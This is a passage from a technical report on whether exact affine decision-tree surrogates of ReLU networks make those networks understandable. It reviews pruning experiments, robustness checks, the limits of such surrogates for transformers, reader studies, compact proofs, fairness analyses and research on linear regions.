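Without pruning, a tree always has 2ᴺ leaves, however few regions the network has. Schlüter measured how much of this growth pruning prevents. He trained 3,000 networks with depths of 2 to 4 and widths of 5 to 20 on six datasets, with 50 random initialisations for each architecture. The datasets ranged from 4 input features (iris flower measurements, for example) to 30 (breast cancer data). As he built and pruned each tree, he recorded the share of new nodes at each level that at least one input could reach.

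A reachable node always has at least one reachable child, so each level multiplies the number of nodes by a factor between 1 and 2. The share of infeasible paths was larger in deeper layers and also depended on the number of inputs and the widths of earlier layers.

The average counts explain the first two of these findings. By the estimate Nⁿ/n!, adding a 21st unit to a network with four inputs multiplies the number of regions by (21/20)⁴, or about 1.2. The tree opens two branches at every node, so about 40% of the new branches must be infeasible. For the breast cancer data, a first layer of up to 20 units has fewer units than inputs, so each unit doubles the number of regions and there are no branches to prune.

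A narrow layer can limit the number of activation patterns in later layers. If a layer has only two units, every later layer depends on just those two outputs, however wide it is. Eight units in the next layer can then have at most 1 + 8 + 28 = 37 patterns instead of 256, even if the network has hundreds of inputs.

Schlüter reports the saving at each level but not the total tree sizes, so the experiment does not show how large a network the method can handle. It does show that pruning is indispensable for small inputs, because pruning reduces the tree from the upper limit of 2ᴺ towards the much lower average. He suggests that larger networks may need simplifications that change the function, in which case the surrogate would no longer be exact.

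### Handwritten digits with two and six inputs

Nolte, Schlüter and colleagues (2023), in *The Power of Typed Affine Decision Structures*, tried to use the trees to check whether an MNIST classifier is robust around a given image. A classifier is robust in this sense if its answer stays the same when every pixel changes by at most a small amount ε. Checking this requires only the part of the tree that covers a small box around the image, and the classifier is robust if every feasible path in that part ends in the same digit. But the box still has 784 dimensions, and the direct approach worked only for very small networks.

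They therefore reduced the number of inputs with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a dataset varies most. An image's positions along the first k directions then replace its 784 pixel values. PCA can be used in two ways.

One can leave the network unchanged and search only changes to the image that combine the first k directions. Any misclassified image found this way is a real failure of the original network. But if the search finds none, the network may still fail for a change in one of the other directions, so this method cannot prove robustness.

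To obtain proofs, Nolte and colleagues changed the network. The altered classifier first reduces every image to k numbers and passes only these to the ReLU layers, so the tree needs only k inputs. They then had to translate a guarantee about the k numbers into one about pixels. If every pixel changes by at most ε, the position along a direction p changes by at most

ε · (|p₁| + |p₂| + … + |p₇₈₄|).

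Because p has length 1, the sum in brackets is at most √784 = 28. Its largest value for the first six directions of MNIST was about 20. So if the smaller classifier's answer stays the same whenever each of the k numbers changes by at most 0.3, the altered classifier's answer stays the same whenever each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, changes by at most 0.3/20 = 0.015.

Accuracy was best when they trained the network on the reduced images from the start. All the networks had five layers of ten units:

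| Inputs | Accuracy on test images | Nodes in the tree around one image |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 46% | 51 |
| 6 | 74% | about 4,600 |
| 784 | 91% | – |

With two inputs, the example was an image of a nine that the network classified correctly. The tree contained nearby regions where the network's answer was wrong, so the network was not robust at 0.3. A point from one of these regions gave an image that looks almost identical to the original, but the network classifies it as a five. The tree describes all such failures within the box of reduced coordinates.

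Going from two inputs to six made the tree about 90 times larger, even though the tree covered only the region around a single image. With six inputs, the network still misclassified a quarter of the digits. Accuracy reached 90% with roughly a tenth of the original inputs, which is far more than six.

Nolte and colleagues do not consider it a disadvantage that the guarantee applies to the altered network. They argue that a neural network is only the result of a heuristic training process and has no value beyond its accuracy, so one may replace it with another that is nearly as accurate and easier to verify. That is reasonable for someone who wants a reliable digit reader, but it does not support the claim that the tree is the natural representation of a given network's semantics, because the tree represents the denotation of a different network.

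### Networks that are not piecewise linear

A network must be piecewise linear to have an exact tree. Convolutions, max pooling (which keeps the largest of several neighbouring values) and residual connections (which add a layer's input to its output) are piecewise linear, and Schlüter covers them. A recurrent network, which feeds its state back into itself, also qualifies if one fixes the number of steps and writes them out as layers.

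Most language models are transformers, and their main components do not qualify. The open models Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 contain three kinds of operation that are not piecewise linear:

- **Gated activations.** The Swish function is x·σ(x), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Its slope is 0.5 at x = 0 and about 0.93 at x = 1, and it changes continuously in between, so no interval has a single affine formula. Some models also multiply the result by a second function of the input.
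- **Normalisation.** The model divides a list of numbers by a measure of its overall size, which depends on the same list.
- **Softmax attention.** The model computes how strongly each token (a word or part of a word) should draw on the others, turns these scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and uses them to average information from the tokens.

Attention would still not be piecewise linear if a piecewise-linear function replaced the softmax. The scores are products of queries and keys, which both depend on the input, and the weights then multiply the values, which also depend on it. A product of two linear functions is quadratic, and dividing the input space into finitely many pieces does not make it affine on each piece.

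One could approximate each of these operations with short straight segments over a limited range of inputs. The tree would then be exact for the approximation, and one would need a separate proof of how far the approximation can be from the model. Replacing Swish with ReLU, for example, causes an error of up to about 0.28 in a single unit, and later layers can amplify it. Doubling the number of segments reduces the largest error for a smooth curve to about a quarter, but adds branches to the tree at every unit. With s segments per unit, the maximum number of leaves rises from 2ᴺ to sᴺ.

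The number of inputs would make the surrogate too large to build in any case. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, represents each token as a vector of 3,072 numbers. If its first layer had that many ordinary ReLU units with weights in general position, the possible values of a single token's vector would produce all 2³⁰⁷² patterns of active and inactive units, which is more than 10⁹²⁴.

Nolte and colleagues point out that verifiers which search through on/off patterns are also restricted to piecewise-linear networks. Verifiers that only compute outer bounds on the output can handle smooth functions too, but they sometimes fail to prove a true statement. The restriction therefore comes from requiring an exact list of affine pieces.

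### A linear map for one prompt

It seems that a surrogate can be built for language models after all. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) shows that, for any given input sequence, one can compute one matrix per token that together reproduce the model's output with a relative error of about one in a million at standard numerical precision, which is small enough to attribute to rounding. Golden demonstrates this for six families of open models of up to 70 billion parameters.

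The method freezes the non-linear part of each operation at the value it has for the chosen input. For Swish at x = 1, the factor σ(x) is about 0.73, so the frozen version is the linear function 0.73x. Golden also freezes the divisor in normalisation and the weights in attention. Everything that remains is linear in the input, and since these models use no biases, multiplying it together gives a single matrix for each token.

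The function 0.73x agrees with Swish at x = 1, but at x = 2 it returns 1.46, while Swish returns 1.76. It is also not the best linear approximation near x = 1, where the slope of Swish is 0.93. Similarly, freezing one of the two factors of x² at 3 gives 3x, which equals 9 at x = 3, as x² does, but this does not show that x² is linear around 3.

In a ReLU network, the formula for one input holds throughout that input's activation region, but Golden's matrices hold only at the input they were computed for. He writes that the function is "not piecewise linear" and that the matrices will be extremely different a short distance away. His title uses "locally linear" to mean linear at one point, whereas a mathematician would expect it to mean linear in a neighbourhood of that point.

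Agreement at a single point is also a very weak condition. For any nonzero input x and any output y, the matrix yxᵀ/(xᵀx) sends x to y, whatever function produced y. Golden's matrices are interesting because they come from the model's own weights. For the prompt "The bridge out of Marin is the", he found the matrices' strongest directions and looked up which tokens these resemble. Many were related to the prompt or to possible next words, such as "bridge", "highway" and "Golden". This may reveal something about how the model arrives at one prediction, but it does not describe the function the model computes.

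Golden already answers part of this objection. A language model receives only tokens, so its inputs are separate points in the space of number lists, and what happens between these points may not matter. An exact surrogate therefore needs separate matrices for each sequence. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ sequences of ten tokens. The complete collection would be a lookup table with one entry per sequence, and a reader could not learn from one entry what the model does with any other sequence.

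## Can people understand a network through its exact surrogate?

A tree can give the same output as the network for every input without helping its reader understand the network's function. "Semantics" here means the denotation, so the question is whether someone with the tree understands that function better than someone with only the network.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) raises a general objection to explaining opaque models. She argues that if an explanation were completely faithful to a model, it would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. If it differs from the model, it must be wrong for some inputs. She concludes that people who make high-stakes decisions should use a simple model from the start.

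An exact tree is never wrong, so only the first half of this argument applies to it. The tree equals the network only as a function, so it can still help people understand the network if its form is easier to follow. For example, "47 × 53" and "2,491" denote the same number, but the second form makes it easier to see that the number is below 2,500. Rudin's argument would then be a reason to discard the network and use the tree, which is reasonable for |x − y| but not for a tree with tens of thousands of nodes.

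In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), Zachary Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can take in the whole model at once and work out its prediction in a reasonable time. By this standard, no type of model is transparent regardless of size, and a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact network. Lipton also notes that a tree's total size can grow much faster than the length of the path that one input takes through it.

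The network Schlüter trained on census data illustrates both points. It has 442 weights and biases, and working out one prediction by hand takes 400 multiplications. With the recorded sex fixed as male, its tree has 81,803 nodes, but a single path contains at most 41 tests, each on a combination of six features, so following it takes at most about 250 multiplications. Following one person through the tree is therefore somewhat less work than running the network by hand, but understanding the whole tree is far more.

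### Experiments with readers

In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Comprehensibility of Decision Table, Tree and Rule Based Predictive Models* (2011), Huysmans, Dejaeger and colleagues measured participants' accuracy, speed and confidence when solving problems with decision tables, binary decision trees and two kinds of rules. One kind, oblique rules, used affine inequalities as conditions, like the tests in an affine decision tree. Decision tables did best on all three measures. Participants were generally less accurate, slower and less confident with larger representations.

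The formulas at the leaves can also cause difficulty. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues ran experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Participants saw linear models that predicted apartment prices from two or eight features, with the coefficients either shown or hidden. People who saw the coefficients of a two-feature model were better at predicting its output. But people who saw a model's coefficients were worse at noticing when it made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to process.

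Neither study tested affine decision trees, so the results don't show at what size such a tree becomes useless. But they weaken the argument that a tree of linear models is interpretable because people can read small trees and small linear models. Even eight coefficients caused problems, and a leaf of an image classifier's tree has hundreds for each class.

Schlüter's thesis separates the information a method produces from the understanding a person gains from it. Understanding depends on what the person already knows, and more information about a system can even reduce a user's trust in it. The thesis aims to provide the information and states that "stakeholder understanding" is beyond its scope. Its final chapter suggests that psychologists and philosophers could help turn the trees into explanations for people with little prior knowledge.

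### Understanding as a short proof

Researchers can also measure understanding without asking people, by measuring how much it shortens the work of proving something about a network. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using 151 small transformers trained to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned, so this research concerns the network's procedure as well as its denotation.

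These transformers use softmax attention and have no exact affine tree. But there are only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so a program can check them all. On average, the transformers are correct on 99.92% of them.

Gross and colleagues proved lower bounds on a model's accuracy. Each proof combines a general argument that a certain calculation on the weights never overestimates the accuracy with a record of that calculation for the particular model. The record makes up almost all of the proof, so they estimate the proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation.

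The transformers use a simple method that hardly depends on the order of the numbers. Each one gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is one smaller, then copies what it attends to. A number therefore gets almost 500 times as much attention as one that is five smaller, and the largest number usually dominates.

This knowledge makes much shorter proofs possible. One of them considers only sequences with at most three different numbers. If the model handles all the relevant sequences of this kind correctly, a mathematical property of attention guarantees that it also handles the sequences with four different numbers. Still shorter proofs replace parts of the model with simpler approximations and assume that whatever is left over does as much damage as possible. The table gives averages over the 151 models:

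| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| check every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% | 2³⁰ |
| at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.31% | 2¹⁴ |
| shorter proof with approximations | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2¹³ |
| the same without one refinement | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2¹³ |

The last column counts the values that must still be looked up after accepting the proof's assumptions about the model's structure. Checking every input assumes no structure, so it leaves 64 output scores for each of 2²⁴ sequences, or 2³⁰ numbers. The second proof is about four million times shorter and leaves far fewer numbers unexplained. Across 102 ways of constructing a proof, shorter proofs generally left less unexplained.

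The refinement that separates the last two rows shows how understanding can improve a proof without making it longer. Suppose a program has to find a lower bound for the sum of y and z − y, where y lies between 0 and 10 and z between 0 and 1. Minimising the two terms separately gives 0 − 10 = −10, although the sum equals z and never falls below 0. Someone who knows that the second term depends mostly on y can move the −y into the first term before minimising and get a much tighter bound. Gross and colleagues applied this idea where they knew which quantities varied little.

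An exact tree resembles the first row of the table, since using one to settle a question about a network means going through the cases one by one. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because a leaf covers infinitely many inputs with one formula, whereas the exhaustive proof makes no use of the similarity between inputs. But the tree does not explain why its leaves fit together as they do. For the networks trained on XOR, Schlüter and colleagues note that a person would solve the task with |x − y|. "Roughly |x − y|" is a better short answer to what the trained network does than its tree is, even though only the tree is exact.

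The table also shows that every proof shorter than the exhaustive one gave a weaker guarantee. An exact surrogate cannot be shortened this way, because it would no longer be exact. For larger networks, the loss in the guarantee may be much greater. When Gross and colleagues approximated several of the model's matrices separately, the errors were small, but their worst possible combination was so large that the guarantee became worthless. They suspect there is often no short explanation of why such errors fail to add up in practice. If so, a large network may have no description that is both short and provably close to exact.

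Their evidence comes from a toy task, and they acknowledge that the proofs led to no qualitatively new insights. Their measure counts unexplained numbers and does not test whether a person has understood anything.

### The tree as a store to query

Defenders of the tree can reply that nobody has to read all of it. Schlüter and colleagues describe their trees as collecting all the explanations of single predictions in an "efficient query structure". People can use a database without reading every record, and a balanced tree with a million leaves needs only about 20 tests to reach the right one. In this view, a large tree is acceptable in return for transparency because a program does the searching.

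The user can ask for the path of one input, all inputs that are assigned a certain class, or all inputs on which two networks differ. For classifiers with many classes, Schlüter and colleagues recommend looking at each class separately, since this typically gives much smaller trees that are easier to understand.

This is a good answer to the complaint that the tree is too long to read. But OpenBox computes a single path from the network without building the tree, so only questions about many inputs at once justify the tree's size. Nolte and colleagues consider a full explanation of even a medium-sized network "well out of scope", which is why their MNIST study built only the part of the tree around one image.

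### What the fairness trees showed

The full tree was useful in the fictional loan example. With the applicant's sex fixed, each network had only two inputs and ten hidden units, so it had at most 56 activation regions. Schlüter could plot all of them against age and income.

The plots show at a glance that women needed about $8,000 more income than men of the same age, which would be much harder to find in a list of inequalities. A network trained on data without the bias had almost the same boundary for both sexes, which supports Schlüter's conclusion that the bias came from the data rather than the networks' design or training.

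The census example had too many features for such a plot. The network classified 83.5% of the people in the test set correctly. Although Schlüter had added a term to the training that penalises unfairness, the network still predicted an income above $50,000 for 23% of men and 3% of women. Among people who earned that much, it predicted this correctly for 54% of the men and 23% of the women. These figures come from running the network on the test data.

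The slice in which the prediction depended on sex in 72% of the area was the most extreme of many. Schlüter took all 1,314 people in the test set whose prediction changed with their recorded sex, varied two features at a time, and built a small new tree for each slice. The regions that favoured men were considerably larger than those that favoured women, which covered at most 6.85% of any slice.

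None of these results required the 808,713-node difference tree. One could use it to answer questions that can't be answered from the slices, such as whether the network ever favours women above a certain age. But Schlüter mainly uses it to show how much pruning reduces tree size. He did not test whether other people interpret the slice plots correctly.

A slice can also mislead because some of its points describe people who are unlikely to exist. It changes two features and keeps the rest fixed, so it can include a 20-year-old with the education and capital gains of a 60-year-old. Schlüter reduces this problem by taking the fixed values from real people, but the combinations at the edges of the plot may still be implausible.

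### Slices around adversarial images

An adversarial example is an input that a network misclassifies even though it differs only slightly from one the network classifies correctly. Schlüter looked for them in Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes, shoes and bags. His network had three hidden layers of 15 units and an accuracy of 84.9%. He moved each picture a distance of 0.01 in the direction that most increased the network's error and found 111 adversarial examples among 50,000 training images.

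He then took a plane through the 784-dimensional input space around some of these images. One axis was the direction of the attack, and the other was the direction along which the whole dataset varies most. The result is an exact map of the network's outputs on the plane, like those SyReNN computes.

The maps extend up to a distance of 2 from the adversarial image along each axis, 200 times the size of the original attack. A change of this size, spread evenly over 784 pixels, would alter each by only 2/√784, or about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. Within this range, the network classified variations of one coat as a bag or as trousers, and variations of an ankle boot as a sneaker. Confusing a boot with a sneaker is understandable, but a person would not mistake the coat for a bag.

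The maps show that the mistakes fill whole areas rather than isolated points, which the list of 111 examples could not have shown. Schlüter sees this as evidence that the attack points towards a region with many adversarial examples. That is true of the slices he shows, but they all pass through images that the network already gets wrong, so they are not a fair sample of the input space. He did not build a tree for the whole network, and he relied on his own judgment of whether the altered images still looked like the original item.

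### Explaining a prediction with part of the network

The exact formula for a region can itself be a poor explanation. Lim, Jo and colleagues (2024), in *Pathwise Explanation of ReLU Neural Networks*, give an example with two inputs. Its first hidden layer contains the units

h₁ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 4).

The network then computes max(0, h₁ − h₂ + 2) − 1 and predicts the positive class if the result is above zero. At the point (1, 4), h₁ is 3, h₂ is 1 and the output is 3. All three units are on, so the exact formula for the region is

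(x₂ − x₁) − (x₁ + x₂ − 4) + 1 = 5 − 2x₁.

The second input, x₂, drops out of the formula because its effect in favour of the positive class through h₁ cancels its effect against it through h₂. Lim and colleagues consider such a formula a mixed message. They prefer to explain the positive prediction through h₁ alone, which gives x₂ − x₁ + 1, where x₂ counts in favour of the class.

Which formula is better depends on the question. The exact formula is better for predicting the effect of a small change in x₂, because it correctly shows that the output stays the same. The formula through h₁ wrongly predicts a change, and even at (1, 4) it returns 4 instead of 3. But someone who wants to know how the network arrived at its answer needs to know that x₂ is involved, and the exact formula doesn't show that.

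For larger networks, Lim and colleagues select a few units in each layer that contribute most to the chosen class and add up the contributions that pass through them. They tested this with ten classes of photographs on VGG-16, an image classifier. For a picture of a fox, one set of units highlighted the eyes and another the ears. When the network misclassified a praying mantis as a prison, the method highlighted a background that looked like bars.

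They also compared the method with others by adding or removing the pixels that each method rates as important. A good explanation should make the network's confidence rise quickly when someone adds these pixels and fall quickly when someone removes them:

| Method | Score for adding (higher is better) | Score for removing (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| selected units | 0.936 | 0.179 |
| exact formula for the region | 0.883 | 0.215 |
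| integrated gradients | 0.926 | 0.176 |
| blur integrated gradients | 0.924 | 0.168 |

The selected units did better than the exact formula on both measures, although two other methods were slightly better at identifying pixels to remove. The exact formula is at a disadvantage because removing many pixels usually moves the image out of the region where the formula holds. These scores measure how the network's output changes when the image is changed, not whether a person understands the prediction. The method works on one image at a time, so it does not need the tree.

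### "Why" and "why not" in control policies

A control policy is a function that chooses actions for a machine, such as an autonomous ship. *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* (Woods, Ryan and Alexander, 2026) proposes to explain why such a policy chose an action and why it did not choose another.

For a "why" question, the algorithm finds the activation region of the current input and adds the inequalities that make the chosen action score highest. It then uses linear programs to remove every inequality that follows from the others. For a "why not" question, it first checks whether the other action could score highest somewhere in the same region. If not, it tries activation patterns that differ in one unit, then two, and so on, until it finds a region where the other action can score highest. The answer consists of the inequalities on which the two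 regions differ.

Suppose a vehicle brakes whenever the output of the two-unit network from the start of the report is above 0.5. At x = 0.7, the formula is x and the region is 0 < x ≤ 1, so the algorithm would explain the braking by 0.5 < x ≤ 1. The lower limit is a real reason, since the vehicle would not brake below it. The upper limit is not, because only the formula changes at x = 1 and the vehicle keeps braking until x reaches 1.5.

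Woods and colleagues call such an explanation "minimally complete", but it is minimal only as a description of one region. A surrogate of the whole function would show that the braking range continues into the next region. In this case, a larger part of the tree would give a simpler and more accurate explanation than a single leaf.

The method avoids building the whole tree in most cases. A "why" answer takes one linear program per inequality, but a "why not" search can go through every activation pattern in the worst case. Woods and colleagues expect the search to stop much earlier in practice, although they did not measure this.

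They worry that explanations will grow with the network because every unit adds an inequality. This may be less of a problem than they suggest once the redundant inequalities are removed. Gaines and Bi proved that a region in a network with five inputs has at most ten neighbours on average, however many units there are. But each inequality usually combines all the inputs, so even ten are difficult to interpret, and this is the harder problem. For policies with few inputs, Woods and colleagues suggest giving the corners of the region instead, so that a user can read off the range of each input. In higher dimensions there can be far too many corners, since a 20-dimensional box has about a million.

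The researchers describe their explanations as "arguably not very satisfying" because the inequalities are numerous and complex. They did not test the explanations with users, and they say that feedback from users and regulators, for example in shipping, is a necessary next step.

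## Do linear regions match the way a trained network behaves?

In the braking example, the vehicle starts to brake at x = 0.5, in the middle of a linear region, and keeps braking across the boundary at x = 1. Even in a network with two units, then, behaviour can change within a region and stay the same across a boundary. An exact surrogate divides the input space wherever the formula changes, however slightly. Regions are good units for describing a trained network if these divisions mostly fall where its behaviour changes in some way that matters. Otherwise, much of the surrogate records distinctions that have no practical effect. In this section, "semantics" means the denotation, except in connection with the polytope lens, where it means what a network's internal states stand for.

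### Neighbours with almost the same formula

Suppose a network has the hidden units h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, x − 0.5) and the output h₁ + 0.001·h₂. For inputs between 0 and 0.5 the output is x, and above 0.5 it is 1.001x − 0.0005, so an exact tree needs a separate leaf for each range. But using x for every input between 0 and 1 would change the output by at most 0.0005. With 100 units like h₂, placed at different points between 0 and 1 and with weights that alternate between 0.001 and −0.001, the tree has 101 leaves for inputs in that range, and the output stays within 0.001 of x.

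When an input crosses the boundary of a single unit, the matrix W of the affine formula changes by the product uvᵀ, where v is the rate at which the unit's value changes with the input and u is the rate at which the outputs change with the unit's value. The change is small if either u or v is small. In the example, v = 1 and u = 0.001, so the slope changes by only 0.001. In the two-unit network from the start of the report, the second unit has v = 1 and u = −2, so the slope drops from 1 to −1, which makes a sharp peak. The two boundaries look alike in a list of regions, despite this difference in size.

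### The polytope lens

In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) argued for interpreting networks in terms of regions. Researchers had mostly tried to assign meanings to single units or to directions, which are weighted combinations of the units in a layer. Many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to unrelated things, such as one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. Directions often have a single meaning, but it can depend on scale. When Black and colleagues scaled up a layer's activations for a picture of a cougar, without changing their direction, the classifier's answer became "cheetah".

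The regions in this proposal differ from the leaves of an affine decision tree because Black and colleagues treat the outputs of one hidden layer as the input space and divide it according to which units in the later layers are on. For one layer of InceptionV1, this space has 40,768 dimensions. They define a feature as a group of nearby regions with similar affine functions, not as a single region. Neighbouring regions should have similar functions because they differ in only one unit, but this assumes that no weights are unusually large. Sharkey later acknowledged that neighbouring functions can differ arbitrarily if the weights are unbounded.

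Black and colleagues tested three predictions. The first was that a polysemantic direction passes through several groups of regions that each have one meaning. They clustered hidden activations from InceptionV1 and from a small version of the language model GPT-2, and most clusters had one recognisable theme, such as a type of animal or strings of DNA. Clustering only the on/off patterns also gave meaningful groups, though "on" and "off" are approximate in GPT-2 because it uses a smooth relative of the ReLU. But most of the directions that a standard method found in the same activations also had a single meaning, so the experiment gives little reason to prefer regions to directions.

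They also predicted that boundaries would be denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. For each pair of images, they counted the later units whose state differed and divided by the distance between the two activations. The density was higher between classes, by a small but statistically clear margin that grew towards the output. This difference did not appear in an untrained network, so training must have produced it. It is the best evidence in the paper that boundaries are related to meaning, but its small size also shows that the connection is weak.

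The last prediction was that scaling an activation up or down changes the classifier's predicted class where the boundaries are dense. This was only partly right. The boundaries were densest about halfway between the original activation and zero, but the class often changed far from zero, where boundaries were sparse. The researchers concluded that dense boundaries mark at most the inner limit of the range in which a direction keeps its meaning.

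They were "not sure" whether the gains were worth the added complexity. One drawback is that a cluster cannot be broken into parts. With directions, one can hope to add "duck" to "sunny day" and get a duck on a sunny day. In the discussion, a reader asked how regions would support anything similar, and Sharkey agreed that this had to be solved before polytopes could be really useful for describing a network's mechanisms.

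### Directions, normalisation and noise

Other readers pointed out that every ReLU network, even one with random weights, divides its inputs into regions, so the existence of regions isn't evidence that they are useful. The clusters strictly show only that similar images have nearby activations, which these readers found unsurprising. Stronger evidence would be a single polysemantic direction along which the activations fall into separate, meaningful groups.

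A more specific objection concerned layer normalisation, the step in which a transformer subtracts the mean from a list of numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so that (3, 3, 1, 1) and (30, 30, 10, 10) both become (1, 1, −1, −1). *Because of LayerNorm, Directions in GPT-2 MLP Layers are Monosemantic* points out that GPT-2 normalises its activations before each block of ordinary units, so all vectors that point in the same direction reach the block as the same point and go through the same affine function. Within one such block, this rules out the first prediction of the polytope lens. Regions still exist on the sphere of normalised vectors, however, and adding a second direction to the first can still move a vector into another region. The post uses "monosemantic" to mean only "subject to one affine function", which is much weaker than having one meaning that a person could name.

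Beren Millidge and Lee Sharkey, who both worked on the paper, have since moved towards other units of analysis. In *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, Millidge argues that networks represent features mostly as directions, even though the function from input to output is clearly not linear. His evidence is circumstantial. For example, people can often remove a concept from a model by erasing a linear subspace, and can merge models by averaging their weights. He estimates that representations are "90% linear" but calls the number uncalibrated. He also mentions an unwelcome explanation, that researchers find linear features because those are the only ones they can recognise. In the AXRP podcast interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), Sharkey describes later work that breaks up a network's parameters instead of its activations.

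The essay *On polytopes* calls individual regions "a geometric form of noise". Its example is a network that approximates sin(x) between 0 and π with straight segments. The segments can start and end almost anywhere, so a reader learns very little about the sine curve from their exact lengths.

Suppose two networks each approximate the sine curve between 0 and π by joining points on it with straight lines, with neighbouring points at most 0.3 apart. Each network stays within 0.3²/8, or about 0.011, of the sine. Both lie on or below it, so they also differ from each other by at most 0.011. Yet they may have no boundary in common between 0 and π. This weakens a result from the section on uniqueness, because although a function determines its linear regions, an almost identical function can have completely different ones.

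*On polytopes* accepts that the density of regions is informative, because a network needs more segments where the function it approximates bends more. It discusses an experiment by Humayun and colleagues in which boundaries were dense around the training points early in training and later gathered between the classes. This result fits the small difference in density that Black and colleagues found. But these findings support using density as a rough measure of curvature, which can also be measured in other ways, and give no reason to list each region with its formula.

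### Measuring how much a function bends

Gamba, Chmielewski-Anders and colleagues (2022), in *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?*, compared the number of regions on a path with how far the function departs from a straight line there. Their measure, absolute deviation, takes a segment between two inputs x₀ and x₁ and draws the straight line a between the network's outputs at the two ends. It then adds up the gap along the segment:

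∫ |f(x) − a(x)| dx.

Both of the small networks above have one boundary on a suitable segment of length 1. The output of the two-unit network rises from 0.5 to 1 and falls back to 0.5 on the segment from 0.5 to 1.5, which gives a triangle of area 0.25. The nearly straight network gives a triangle of area 0.000125 on the segment from 0 to 1. Both segments have two regions, but the deviation differs by a factor of 2,000.

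Gamba and colleagues trained eight-layer VGG and 18-layer ResNet image classifiers, mainly on CIFAR-10. They followed 1,024 closed paths through the input space, each connecting a training image to copies of it shifted by a few pixels. Across these paths, the rank correlation between the number of regions and the deviation was between −0.15 and 0.27, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation.

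They also made the task harder by corrupting some of the labels and training each network until it had memorised all of them. With 20% of the labels corrupted, the deviation was higher than with clean labels on nearly every path, for both kinds of network. The number of regions rose on 95% of the paths for the ResNet and on none for the VGG. Using region counts to judge which function was more complicated would therefore give opposite answers for the two architectures.

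Another experiment used ResNets of increasing width, with 20% of the labels corrupted. The deviation rose until the network was just large enough to memorise the data, then both it and the error on new images fell. The number of regions grew throughout. Beyond the size needed to memorise the data, larger networks had longer exact descriptions but smoother functions, because their neighbouring regions were more alike.

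The measure covers only chosen paths near training images, and it depends on the scale of the output. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten multiplies the deviation by ten without changing any of its decisions. Still, the experiments show that some regions contribute far more than others to what a trained network does.

### Similar accuracy, different regions

Training methods can also change the regions without much effect on accuracy. *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) compared networks trained with different settings, including batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values using averages over a batch of training examples, and dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. According to the summary in *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory*, both led to more linear regions. Batch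 normalisation gave regions of more uniform size, with boundaries closer to right angles and larger differences in slope between neighbours. Dropout gave more regions around the borders between classes, with boundaries closer to parallel.

The networks may compute different functions despite their similar accuracy, and the differences may matter for something other than accuracy. The survey also describes a form of training that enlarges the linear regions and makes the network more robust. So the geometry of the regions can be relevant to behaviour, but it doesn't describe the task, because the same task leads to different geometries.

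Two studies from 2026 add to this. Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, compared seven ways of training the same network on MNIST and FashionMNIST. Three use labels. The other four are self-supervised, which means that they learn from unlabelled images, for example by giving similar outputs to two altered versions of one picture. After 100 passes through the data, the researchers counted the exact regions in a plane defined by three images from different classes:

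| Method | Labels | MNIST accuracy | MNIST regions | FashionMNIST accuracy | FashionMNIST regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | yes | 88.0% | 12,817 | 80.1% | 78,178 |
| Triplet loss | yes | 85.3% | 7,365 | 82.0% | 41,413 |
| SupCon | yes | 85.6% | 11,349 | 80.7% | 40,988 |
| SimCLR | no | 83.5% | 4,297 | 75.7% | 8,080 |
| MoCo | no | 66.4% | 8,731 | 70.9% | 35,996 |
| SimSiam | no | 79.2% | 3,653 | 75.2% | 10,731 |
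| BYOL | no | 67.7% | 3,730 | 76.4% | 20,946 |

Most of the self-supervised networks had far fewer regions, though they were also less accurate. At nearly equal accuracy on MNIST, SupCon had 7,200 regions (83.7% accuracy) and SimCLR had 4,297 (83.5%). Muthivhi and van Zyl attribute the lower counts to the training objective. They argue that pulling altered versions of an image together encourages them to share an activation pattern, which merges regions.

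Their own table fits poorly with their suggestion that such measurements can be reliable indicators of a model's performance. On MNIST, SimSiam and BYOL had almost the same number of regions, but their accuracy differed by more than 11 points. MoCo had twice as many regions as SimCLR, and its accuracy was 17 points lower.

In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) kept the network and training procedure fixed and made the task harder by adding more and more points with random labels. They listed every linear region within a bounded part of the input space. The number of regions fell sharply as the task got harder, although one might expect it to rise. In the hardest cases, the network often failed to form useful borders between the classes.

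The drop was not due to a lack of capacity. Qi and colleagues prove that a ReLU network with layers of n₁, …, n_L units has at most (n₁ + 1) · … · (n_L + 1) pieces along a straight line, so three layers of nine units could be enough for 1,000 pieces, and no three-layer network with fewer units could have that many. But this is only what some choice of weights might achieve, and training may not find those weights.

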